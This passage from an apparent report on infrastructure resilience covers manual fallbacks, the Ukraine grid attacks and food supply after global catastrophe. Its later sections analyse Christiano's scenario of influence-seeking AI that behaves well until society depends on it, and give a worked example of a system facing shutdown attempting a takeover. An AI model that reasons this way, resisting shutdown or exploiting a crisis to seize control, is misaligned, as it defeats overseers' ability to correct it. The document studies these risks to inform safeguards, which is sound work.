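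Staff also need to reach one another. Pinero argues that CI Fortify tells utilities to expect unreliable phones without explaining how their staff would coordinate. Pinero acknowledges that BlackBerry sells emergency communications. The July guide tells operators to set up emergency communication in advance but gives no details. A small utility with four people on call could fail to coordinate them even if its equipment worked perfectly.

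Other shortages would affect connected and isolated sites alike. The July guide predicts that operators will compete for fuel, chemicals, contractors and incident responders in a crisis. Ten isolated water plants that rely on the same chemical supplier could all run short if that supplier fails.

### Permanent gaps and disconnection on demand

A system with a permanent air gap is never connected to a network. CI Fortify instead asks for disconnection on demand, in which the system is normally connected and operators cut the links when a threat rises.

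| Objection | Permanent air gap | Disconnection on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Infected USB drives | A risk at every transfer, all year | A risk mainly during isolation, when transfers increase |
| Missed updates | Constant, unless staff carry updates in | Limited to the isolation period |
| Less outside visibility | Permanent | Temporary, and a data diode can reduce it |
| Attackers already inside | Less likely, and they can't send new commands | The main weakness, since they can prepare beforehand |
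| Disconnecting too late | Doesn't apply | Depends on detecting the threat and acting in time |
| Hidden dependencies | Routine operation reveals most of them | Only a full test reveals them |
| Lost coordination with neighbors | Rules out equipment that needs live outside data | Begins during the crisis, when coordination matters most |

The beta-factor model gives a sense of how much reliability an operator can afford to lose by disconnecting a backup. With β at 10% and each supply failing 1% of the time, the backup fails in about 10.8% of the main system's failures. Suppose half of the shared causes arrive over the network, so disconnecting the backup lowers β to 5%. If *q* is the chance that the backup then fails for reasons of its own, the new figure is:

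P(backup fails, given that the main system has failed) = 0.05 + 0.95 × *q*

This stays below 10.8% until *q* reaches about 6%. Disconnection could therefore make the backup about six times less reliable on its own and still leave the hospital or utility better protected. If only a tenth of the shared causes came over the network, β would fall only to 9%, and *q* could rise only to about 2%. An operator should therefore find out what the main system and its backup share before paying to disconnect them.

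A hospital generator needs no live outside data, so with a permanent air gap it loses little beyond remote monitoring, which staff can replace with regular inspections. A transmission company can't air-gap its main control room because the grid needs constant coordination, so disconnection on demand is better there. A reserve control room could use both approaches. Its computers and recovery files would stay offline until staff needed them, and its links to substations would be kept ready to connect. The company would have to update those computers by hand and practice bringing them into service, or the reserve might no longer match the grid when an emergency came.

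## Low-tech backups and the people who run them

Cutting a backup's network links blocks new commands but doesn't remove any software faults the backup already has. Simpler equipment has less software that can fail. A hand-operated switch has no firmware to corrupt, but somebody has to reach it and know when to use it.

### The case for simple equipment

In *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure* (2015), Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andrew Bochman urged power companies to assume that skilled attackers will get into their control networks, and therefore to isolate the most critical equipment from those networks and keep unnecessary code out of it.

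A simple device has fewer hidden states. A float switch in a water tank is either up or down, and a worker can see which. A programmable controller has memory, timers, settings and a firmware version, none of which are visible from the outside. A float switch can stick or corrode, but it can't have a timing bug like the one in FirstEnergy's alarm software.

Engineers can also test everything a simple device does. A device with ten on-off inputs and four bits of memory has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations of input and memory. At one per second, testing them all takes about four and a half hours. A controller with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Learned models are even harder to test because their inputs are usually measurements with many possible values.

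A device without a network connection can't receive a remote command. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* describes a prototype that Roxey built to protect large machines such as a city's water pumps. If a relay reconnects a spinning machine out of step with the grid's alternating current, the forces can wreck it, as INL showed by destroying a generator in its Aurora test. Roxey's box, about the size of two stacked decks of cards, monitors the current and blocks any switching command that would put the pump out of step. The pump keeps its digital controls. Nobody can reprogram the box, and an attacker would have to walk up to it to tamper with it.

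The security researcher Dan Geer argues in *A Rubicon* that older manual mechanisms almost never share common-mode failures, while software mechanisms almost always do. A second copy helps when parts wear out at random, but an attacker who can break one copy can break the other, so he wants different mechanisms instead of more copies.

Geer gives no measurements to support this, and the claim about manual mechanisms is too strong. One flood can block the roads to ten hand-operated valves even if they share no parts, and the only person who knows the order in which to close them can retire. Manual equipment also depends heavily on operating procedures, which carry the most weight in Humphreys' checklist for shared failures.

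### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The attacks cut power to about 225,000 customers and affected more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on interviews with staff, reports that the three attacks occurred within 30 minutes of one another.

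The attackers had prepared for months. They emailed documents containing malware to office staff, stole passwords, and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) found that these connections apparently required no second proof of identity. The attackers caused the blackout by opening the breakers remotely with the companies' control software or remote administration tools, not directly through the malware.

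They also tried to slow the recovery:

- They erased computers, including some operator screens built into substation equipment.
- They corrupted the firmware of devices that connected substations to the control rooms, which made the devices permanently unusable.
- They used a remote management link to schedule the shutdown of backup power supplies for the companies' servers.
- They flooded a call center with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

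The backup power supplies show how a network connection can make a backup fail with the main system. They were meant to keep servers running when the grid failed, but the attackers could also reach them over the network.

The companies responded by disconnecting infected workstations and servers from the grid, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported, and sending engineers to the substations to operate switches by hand. Most of the affected areas had power again within six hours. According to CISA, all three companies were still running under constraints two months later.

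Manual operation worked well in Ukraine, but the conditions were favorable. The attackers wrecked computers and communication devices but left the switches usable. They hit local distribution networks, so crews could reconnect customers to a wider grid that was still running. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the country's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of customers. The attack is therefore good evidence that crews can restore local networks by hand, but not that they could restart a national grid or run one manually for three months.

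Fairley attributes the quick recovery to the grid's fairly limited automation, but SANS and E-ISAC point out that the three companies were attractive targets because attackers could open many of their breakers remotely. The companies had automated enough to be vulnerable but still had manual switches and people who could use them.

In December 2016, a second attack cut about 200 MW of supply in Kyiv, according to Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill*. Staff again restored power by hand, this time in little more than an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers may have been counting on staff to do this. Their malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. If the attempt had worked, crews closing breakers by hand could have reconnected equipment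 with no protection. Staff who switch to manual operation after an attack should therefore check the relays before they restore power.

### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The Ukrainian recovery inspired a group of US senators, led by Angus King and Jim Risch, to propose research into "retro" defenses for the grid. They introduced their bill in 2016 and again in 2017 and 2019. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources noted in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did. A similar attack in the United States might therefore have been harder to recover from.

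Congress enacted a version in December 2019 as part of the annual defense act. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, set up a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories with energy companies that volunteered. The program was to look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical control systems, including the use of "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. Congress authorized $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The measure gave the government no new power to regulate, so it did not require any utility to keep or install a manual control.

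The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* page presents the main results, including a searchable list of more than 75 security standards, 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, model designs for grid networks, and a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. Cyber-informed engineering uses physical and engineering choices to limit the damage an attacker could do. The department's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) reports that by November 2024 the program was working with five utilities and had helped one cooperative add such protections to dozens of microgrids.

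None of the listed results is a trial of analog or manual controls. The act also required a final report on the feasibility of each method studied, but the department's page still describes it as "coming soon". The bill was prompted by Ukrainian crews throwing switches by hand, but it mostly produced better ways to design digital systems. These are useful, but a US utility can't learn from them how long it could operate by hand.

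### Deciding what to simplify

A utility can't make everything simple, so it has to choose what to simplify. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig proposed a principle for that choice in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), which argues that digital systems strengthen their users and make them less secure at the same time. His starting goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, is to prevent cyber insecurity from leaving the United States unwilling or unable to carry out a fundamental national security decision.

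To reach that goal, Danzig recommends giving up some digital benefits in the most important systems. Owners can remove functions they don't need, or add people and non-digital devices so that controlling the software isn't enough to control the outcome. They can also use several different systems for one job. For example, a utility might remove web browsing from its control-room computers, or fit a valve with a mechanical stop that no command can override. The principle is persuasive, but it leaves open which functions to give up.

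Engineers using INL's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering start by identifying the few events that would stop an organization from doing its essential job, and assume that an attacker will get in. They map the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved in each event. They then plan the attack themselves, working out what access and information it would need. Finally, they change the design so that the attack fails, preferably for a physical reason.

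A city's water company might start by considering the loss of all its main pumps, which could take months to replace. The map might show that every pump starts through the same model of relay, and the planned attack might use those relays to reconnect the pumps out of step with the grid. Roxey's box would block this attack, and the company could also convert one pump to manual starting. Mapping also helps guard against accidents, because it can reveal shared parts that nobody had noticed.

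The method takes a lot of expert time, so an organization can apply it to only a few functions, and it covers only the events that participants think of. Simple protective devices have a similar limit. In Power Magazine, Dragos chief executive Robert Lee supports analog protection but warns that it is no "silver bullet", because attackers can also misuse a system's normal functions. The Ukrainian attackers did this by opening breakers, which is an ordinary command that a device designed to stop the Aurora attack would have let through.

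### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have the most detailed rules on when software needs a different kind of backup. A reactor's protection system usually has several redundant channels, so that one broken sensor can't prevent a shutdown. If all the channels run the same software, one bug could disable them all. Knight and Leveson found that writing the software twice doesn't guarantee that the two versions will fail independently.

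Under a 1993 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires companies that want to install digital safety controls to assess what a common-cause software failure would do. If it could disable a safety function, the company must have a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup can perform the same function or a different one that protects the reactor. The policy also calls for separate displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most critical safety functions.

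NRC staff proposed a more flexible policy in August 2022, and the commissioners approved it with changes in May 2023. Companies may now use risk estimates to show how much protection they need against a particular failure. If the risk is low enough, they can rely on measures other than a diverse backup, such as design techniques that make the failure less likely or limit its effects. Separate manual controls remain the default, but a company can propose another approach if its design is comparably safe.

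Neither version requires analog equipment. Depending on the analysis, a company can use:

- a second digital system with a different design
- existing equipment outside the safety system, if its quality is good enough
- action by operators, if they would have enough time
- complete testing, if a device is simple enough to test in every possible state

The AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia have a separate system that can start important safety equipment if the main digital protection system fails.

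The nuclear approach is a better model for utilities than requiring every backup to be analog, because it starts from what the main system and its backup share. But nuclear plants have advantages that most utilities lack. Their operators need licenses and train regularly in simulators, and the regulator can refuse to approve a design. Their backups also have a narrower job: they have to shut the reactor down and keep it cool, while a hospital's or a city's backup has to keep delivering a service.

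### What automation does to operators

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people may struggle to take over from a machine. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that were too difficult to automate, including taking control when something goes wrong. An operator who has only watched the process for years is out of practice and may not know what state it is in. People are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods.

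Bainbridge observed that early automated plants relied on staff who had learned to run them by hand, and warned that their successors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to take over. For example, if a plant needs manual control about once every ten years, at random, and operators stay for eight years, about 45% of them will never run the plant by hand outside a drill.

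Recent evidence that AI weakens skills comes mostly from medicine, education and programming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their centers began using AI in some colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

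*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterward, compared with 67% for those without. This is stronger evidence of cause, but it concerns skills that people never acquired, the problem Bainbridge expected in the second generation of operators. The way people use AI also matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), Turkish high school students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than other students once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

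*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), an older study whose subject is closer to the work of a control room, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact even when they had practiced little, but many had trouble tracking their position and working out what to do next without the automation. If the same is true of grid operators, they will remember how to close a breaker but may struggle to decide which one. None of these studies tested people who run infrastructure, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

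To preserve operators' skills, CISA and its partners recommend in their December 2025 guidance that staff learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. Keeping people involved in decisions also gives them practice for emergencies. The agencies advise operators to set performance limits below which a process returns to a non-AI system, and to explain in their incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information. Models have improved since then, but recent ones still share some errors.

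The non-AI backup can be the old fixed controls, if the utility has kept them. Otherwise the utility has to rely on staff who may never have run the process by hand.

### Grids too complex to run by hand

Rob Manning of EPRI, the electricity research institute, told Power Magazine in 2017 that the grid had become far more complex than the one analog devices used to control. He warned that putting those devices back would have unintended consequences and compromise newer functions, such as integrating renewable energy. The problem has grown since then. Australia alone has more than four million rooftop solar systems, too many for any crew to visit.

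A hypothetical utility with 60 crews and 300 normally unattended substations could switch every substation manually once in seven and a half hours, if each visit took an hour and a half including travel. This is similar to what happened in Ukraine. Keeping one person at every substation around the clock would be much harder. A week has 168 hours, so each post would need 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, and all 300 would need 1,260, before allowing for illness and vacations.

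People are too slow for some jobs, such as stopping the last stage of the Iberian grid collapse. A low-tech backup therefore still needs automatic protection, which relays with fixed settings and no network connection can provide. People can handle slower work, such as restarting the grid.

The utility can reduce the labor by providing less service. SANS and E-ISAC suggest operating a damaged grid as separate islands that crews can restore sooner. If the utility supplies only hospitals, water pumps and other essential users through 30 substations, it needs 126 people instead of 1,260.

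Small solar systems don't necessarily prevent this, because many have inverters that follow fixed rules and work without communication. In Germany, for example, inverters gradually reduce their output by 40% per hertz above 50.2 Hz. If an island with such inverters has 10 MW of solar output but only 7 MW of demand, and its frequency rises to 50.95 Hz, the inverters will cut their output by 30% and balance the island without any message from a control room. Crews would still need another source of power at night, and a shared error in the inverters' settings could disrupt the whole island.

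Manning's objection is therefore convincing against running a whole modern grid by hand, but much weaker against a small manual service for essential users.

### Idle equipment also fails

A simple machine that stands idle can develop a fault that nobody sees. If hidden faults appear at a constant rate λ (lambda) and staff test the machine at intervals of *T*, the average chance that it is broken when needed is approximately:

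P(broken) ≈ λ × *T* / 2

The approximation works when λ × *T* is small. It also assumes that every test finds the fault and that staff repair it immediately. For a machine that develops one hidden fault every five years on average, the exact version of the formula gives these results:

| Time between tests | Chance that the machine is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% |
| Six months | 4.8% |
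| One year | 9.4% |
| Five years | 37% |

In the earlier example, disconnecting a backup was worthwhile only if its own chance of failure stayed below about 6%. This machine would meet that limit if tested every six months, but not if tested once a year. Even regularly tested equipment can fail. The NRC's guidance on power loss at nuclear plants uses reliability targets of 95% and 97.5% for emergency diesel generators.

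Even a frequently tested backup can still fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. After a total blackout, grid operators need black-start units, which are power plants that can start without electricity from the grid. In February 2021, extreme cold brought the Texas grid within minutes of such a blackout. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that nine of the state's 13 primary black-start units had trouble at some point during the freeze, as did six of their 15 backups. The main problems were frozen equipment and a shortage of fuel, which had also disabled ordinary power plants.

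The 15 units that had trouble were not necessarily all out at once, and operators never had to use them for a restart. Still, more than half of the units had problems in the conditions most likely to require a restart. Monthly tests in mild weather would not have revealed these problems. The units needed on-site fuel and protection from the cold, and removing their software would not have helped much.

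### The cost in money and staff

Simple backups can be expensive because the owner pays for equipment and people that seem unnecessary on most days. Geer thinks robustness is well worth the inefficiency. This trade-off is easier to accept for a few essential services than for a whole grid.

Employing the 126 people in the example only for emergencies would cost $12.6 million a year at $100,000 each, or $12.60 per customer for a utility with a million customers. The utility could instead train line workers, meter technicians and office engineers who already work there. Two days of drills a year for all 126 would take 252 working days, or about one full-time job.

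The drills are cheap if the people are already on the payroll. The larger cost is keeping those jobs after automation makes them unnecessary on ordinary days. A 911 center faces the same choice about whether to keep paying staff when AI takes over its non-emergency line. Utilities often borrow crews from one another after storms, so each can employ fewer. But in a disaster that covers several states, every utility may need its own crews, and plans that rely on the same neighbors would then fail together.

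### What a manual backup needs

The utility first has to set a reduced service target, as the CI Fortify guidance recommends for isolated operation. The target has to be specific enough to staff and test, such as "supply 40 MW to six hospitals and the water system for 30 days", so that managers can work out which substations they need and how many people to train. They also have to check that those people could reach their posts without working traffic lights, mobile phones or fuel stations.

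Drills should include decisions as well as switching, because the pilots had lost their decision-making skills. The staff on duty should run the service without their usual software through at least one change of shift. SANS and E-ISAC also recommend rehearsing how to cut remote access quickly.

Regular use is even better than an occasional drill. Geer's example is cash, which remains a practical alternative to electronic payment only while shops accept it. A utility with 30 essential substations could operate a different one by hand each week, so that each had a turn about every seven months. For equipment that develops one hidden fault every five years, this schedule would also keep the chance of an unnoticed fault at about 5.5%.

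Staff need printed, dated procedures at each site, with a diagram that matches the installed equipment. The procedures should tell staff to check the protective relays before anyone closes a breaker. Someone who has never worked at the site should test the procedures by following them in a drill, because an experienced colleague may fill in a missing step without noticing.

A stock of spare parts sized for everyday failures may be too small after an attack. A utility that loses two communication devices in an average year might keep five spares, but an attack like the one in Ukraine could destroy 50 in an afternoon, and the manufacturer might have other customers with the same problem. The utility can either buy enough spares for every essential site or make sure crews can work without the devices, using radios and hand switches.

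## Fallbacks for global catastrophes

Ukrainian crews could restore power by hand partly because the rest of the country's grid was still running. In a disaster that disables services across continents, there might be no working grid to reconnect to, no fuel deliveries and no factory making spare parts. A fallback would then have to provide food, water and some electricity for months or years from whatever people already had nearby.

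Much of the research on such fallbacks comes from people associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded in 2017. They study two main kinds of catastrophe. In the first, electricity fails worldwide, which stops industry. In the second, soot from burning cities or volcanic particles block much of the sunlight and cool the ground.

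### Farming without industry

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much corn, rice, soybean and wheat farmers could grow after a global loss of electricity. These four crops supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. Such a loss could result from an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, a pandemic so deadly that workers stayed at home, or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics.

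Researchers fitted a statistical model that relates present-day crop yields around the world to climate, soil, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then changed the inputs to represent two phases. In the first year, farmers have enough fuel for their machines but only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertilizer, and they lose any irrigation that needs powered pumps. From the second year, the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides are gone, cattle pull the plows, and the only manure comes from those cattle.

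| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The most industrialized farming regions would lose the most yield. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%, while Africa would lose about 26% on average.

The real losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seed supply, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge of older methods because there was too little data on them. It also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, a sign that it has not fully separated the effects of different inputs. An earlier estimate put the overall drop at 60%. Moersdorf and colleagues also assume that enough transport survives to bring supplies to farmers and food to the people who need it.

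Whether food can be moved between regions may matter more than the exact yield. In *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017) put world food production at 3.8 billion tonnes of dry food a year and the minimum requirement at 1.5 billion. If production fell by 48%, about 2 billion tonnes would remain, or 130% of the requirement. A 60% fall would leave almost exactly enough. People would have to waste little, eat crops that now feed animals, and move food from regions with a surplus to regions without one. Governments could block that movement by banning exports, and Moersdorf and colleagues warn that such bans can cause hunger even when there is enough food.

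*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger et al., 2016) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. Either way, survival would depend heavily on food distribution, a job that companies are now giving to AI.

### Farming without industry or full sunlight

Denkenberger and colleagues (2017) consider a harder case, in which industry stops and sunlight also falls by half. They propose a sequence of foods that people could produce with hand tools, animals and leftover fuel.

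| Food source | What people would do | Estimated supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stored food | Ration grain and the contents of shops and homes | About 6 months |
| Leaf extract | Grind and press dead leaves, then separate the solids from the juice | 1.5 years |
| Mushrooms on leaves | Grow them indoors on leaf waste | 3 years |
| Mushrooms on logs | Drill holes in dead trees and insert spores | 3 years, starting after 6 months |
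| Fish | Refit cargo ships with sails and fishing gear | Up to 40% of needs for 2.5 years |
| Hardy crops | Spread seed from the Tibetan plateau through the tropics | Enough for everyone after about 3 years |

The leaf estimate shows how rough these calculations are. The world has about 90 billion tonnes of leaves and other non-woody plants. If half is safe to eat and people can extract 5% of that half as food, they would get 2.25 billion tonnes, enough for a year and a half.

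Drilling logs by hand to grow mushrooms would be very slow. At one minute per hole, one person's work would feed only 1.4 people. Giving the leftover wood to cattle could feed about nine times as many people. Cattle could also pull cars with their engines removed. By the paper's figures for vehicles, loads and walking speed, this would provide several times the land transport that the food requires.

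Denkenberger and colleagues show that feeding everyone might be physically possible, but they leave out economics and politics and don't show that people would manage it. They describe their calculations as accurate to within an order of magnitude. In their scenario, supply never falls below 150% of the requirement, but if they had overestimated every source by a factor of two, it would fall to 75%. They also list basic experiments that nobody had done, such as growing mushrooms in log shelters during freezing weather.

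They leave out bacteria that feed on natural gas because growing them requires industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the opposite case, where American farming fails but industry survives, and finds that these bacteria would be one of the most scalable food sources. A country that prepared both methods would have some design diversity, since losing industry would stop production of the bacteria but not the leaf presses.

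For a long infrastructure failure, ALLFED recommends plans for fuel rationing, local food reserves, low-tech food production and crisis communication. Battery-powered or solar-powered radio could carry ration orders and planting advice without a phone network. But EIS Council, which campaigns for preparation for long blackouts, warns in *Communication in a Catastrophe* that the emergency systems that would survive a blackout of several weeks mostly connect staff within one organization. A power company and a water company would need to agree in advance on shared frequencies and calling times.

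### Four catastrophes compared

Whether AI could help distribute food depends on what the catastrophe does to electricity, networks and the AI itself.

| Catastrophe | Electricity and networks | AI-run food distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic winter | Mostly intact | Available |
| Large nuclear war | Destroyed in target countries, unreliable elsewhere | Unavailable in target countries, possibly available elsewhere |
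| Global cyberattack | Equipment mostly intact, software unusable or untrustworthy | Unavailable, or hostile if attackers control it |
| AI systems acting against their operators | Possibly intact | Hostile |

The possibility of a volcanic winter is the strongest objection to a rule that catastrophe fallbacks should be low-tech. In *Feeding Everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) estimate that humanity could survive five years with little sunlight if infrastructure, trade and cooperation held up. AI could help decide which crops to plant, which factories to convert and where to send the food. According to ALLFED, just changing which crops farmers grow in each place could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter, which would raise the same planning problem as a volcanic winter.

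Suppose a country has enough food for 40 million people, but spoilage and misdirected deliveries waste 20% of it, so it can feed only 32 million. If AI planning halves the waste, the country can feed 36 million. If the computers still work, a ban on AI would therefore mean feeding four million fewer people.

The benefit is uncertain. A model trained on ordinary harvests has no data from a volcanic winter, so planners would do better with crop models built on plant biology, which they would have to correct as real harvests came in. Eruptions can also damage networks. In January 2022, one cut the undersea cable that was Tonga's main internet link, and satellites provided only limited backup (OPEC Fund, 2026).

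The effects of a nuclear war depend on its size. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers scenarios from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads. After a small regional war, most of the world would still have electricity and AI. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could directly destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure and reduce industrial output by 25% through broken supply chains. Countries outside the war might therefore keep their data centers but struggle to replace failed parts.

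After a nuclear war, AI in countries that were not targeted could still save many lives by helping people trade food and adapt. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* points out that a prominent estimate that famine could kill more people than the war itself assumes that food trade stops completely and that people adapt little. In the target countries, the fallback would have to work without AI, and its staff would be grieving, hungry or caring for their families. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) argue that existing models of disaster psychology wrongly assume stable institutions and a coordinated recovery. A realistic plan would train more staff than the fallback needs and feed their families.

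**Global cyberattack.** An attack on software would leave most food, lorries and power lines undamaged, so people could resume deliveries manually much sooner than after a nuclear war. Past attacks have been far smaller, and an attacker would normally have to break into many different systems, though a widely used model or update service would make that easier. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* warns that more powerful AI could help hackers attack the systems that transport and store food.

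AI-run distribution might be more dangerous if it kept running on falsified stock records than if it stopped. It could send lorries to empty depots for days while its screens looked normal. Staff would need to compare its records with physical counts and stop using it if the two disagreed.

If AI acted against its operators, electricity and networks might still work well, but the systems that normally coordinate relief would be part of the problem. This is the most speculative of the four cases, and the one in which a backup that shares the main system's AI would be least useful.

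### Christiano's argument about dependence

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out an influential version of the hostile case. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues as follows:

1. Developers train AI by searching through many possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Some of these may seek influence for its own sake, and they would also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence.
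2. Testing may not remove them. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful, seeming helpful becomes the best strategy for a system that wants influence.
3. Such systems behave well at first, and society hands more work to them.
4. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together.
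5. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they can gain more from controlling what comes after a catastrophe.

The trigger would probably be a war, natural disaster or cyberattack. A few AI systems would misbehave in response, and the disruption would push others into conditions unlike their training, where they would fail too. Some systems could fail by accident while others deliberately took advantage of the disorder.

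Christiano doubts that people could withstand many automated systems failing together without a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines. There might be little warning, because engineers who fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people might eventually be unable to reverse their reliance on AI, because the systems doing most of the work would not want them to. The argument is conditional, not a forecast, and in comments on the 2019 post Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

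### Whether powerful systems would have too much to lose

In the comments on Christiano's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to step 5. He argued that the most influential systems would also lose the most in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to prevent one and to police each other. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. Society might not recover from simultaneous coups, but they are unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate.

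Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that AI systems might gain influence faster or more surely through a catastrophe than by working within the rules. The systems might expect people to take back control later. They might also seize resources in the confusion, or people might give them more power to handle the emergency. Wei Dai added that military commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords at about the same time without especially strong coordination.

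A made-up example shows why the two reached different conclusions. Suppose a system's current position is worth 10 units by its own objective, a successful takeover is worth 100, and a failed one leaves it with nothing. If the system maximizes its expected gain, it will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above 10%. If its current position is worth 60, as Ngo's objection supposes, it will need a chance above 60%. But if its operators are about to shut it down, its current position is worth almost nothing, and it will attempt a takeover even with a small chance of success.

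By the same reasoning, a working fallback could be valuable even if nobody ever used it. If people could supply themselves with food and water while they rebuilt, a system would gain less by disabling automation and would be less likely to hold on to power. This would delay step 4, but it would not stop a system that could also defeat the fallback.

Ngo later agreed that a group of AI systems would probably become able to cause and benefit from a catastrophe if alignment remained unsolved, but was "pretty uncertain". The outcome would depend on how many powerful systems remained loyal to people, how they dealt with risk, and whether attack was easier than defense. On rereading the post, Ngo found the scenario too vague and gave it less credence. In particular, the post does not specify whether the AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, so a planner can't use it to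 tell which functions most need a fallback.

### What current evidence shows

Different models often make the same mistakes, as the earlier comparisons showed, so automated systems can fail together even if none of them has bad intentions. Misbehavior can also spread, as in Vaid's experiments, where agents copied a teammate's cheating.

Neither result shows that AI systems would wait until society depended on them and then act together against it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence for one step of a catastrophic scenario does not automatically support the whole sequence. The agents in Vaid's tests copied a shortcut that was in front of them, while Christiano's scenario requires long-term planning and a real opportunity to gain power.

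The lack of an actual case is weak evidence against the scenario, because in it AI systems behave well until society can no longer recover. Researchers can still test individual steps, for example by giving AI systems a simulated chance to seize control and checking whether they behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. Researchers should also test whether different safeguards miss the same behavior. Dung and Mai point out that layers of protection against AI misbehavior are useful only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

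### Fragility without hostile AI

A society can become dangerously dependent on its AI systems even if they all remain loyal. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain kind of complexity makes systems fragile, and that this fragility can be a source of catastrophic or existential risk. Such risks may get less attention than asteroids or pandemics because they come from many interacting failures and are harder to picture.

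The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* defines the fragile world hypothesis as the view that, if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Manheim compares this idea with Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future technology may, by default, allow civilization to be devastated. Manheim's version does not require any single invention to be that dangerous.

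Whether that happens depends on how quickly people reduce fragility. If the chance of collapse stays at 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 63% over 1,000 years and approaches certainty after that. If people instead halve the yearly chance every century, the cumulative chance never exceeds about 18%. The hypothesis is therefore a warning about what happens if safety work falls behind, and doesn't prove that collapse is coming.

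The food system is a good example of the mechanism. Moersdorf and colleagues describe it as "robust, yet fragile", because global trade makes up for small local shortages but relies on a few large exporters. Industrial farms grow more food in normal years but lose more of it when their supplies stop. AI planning could widen this gap between normal years and crises if it reduced everyday waste but left smaller stocks and fewer people who could manage without AI.

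### How a hostile AI could attack a fallback

Low-tech fallbacks such as grain stores and hand pumps can outlast an AI outage because they work without AI. They could also help against hostile AI systems confined to computers. People could stop following the systems' instructions, disconnect equipment and live on local supplies while they rebuilt.

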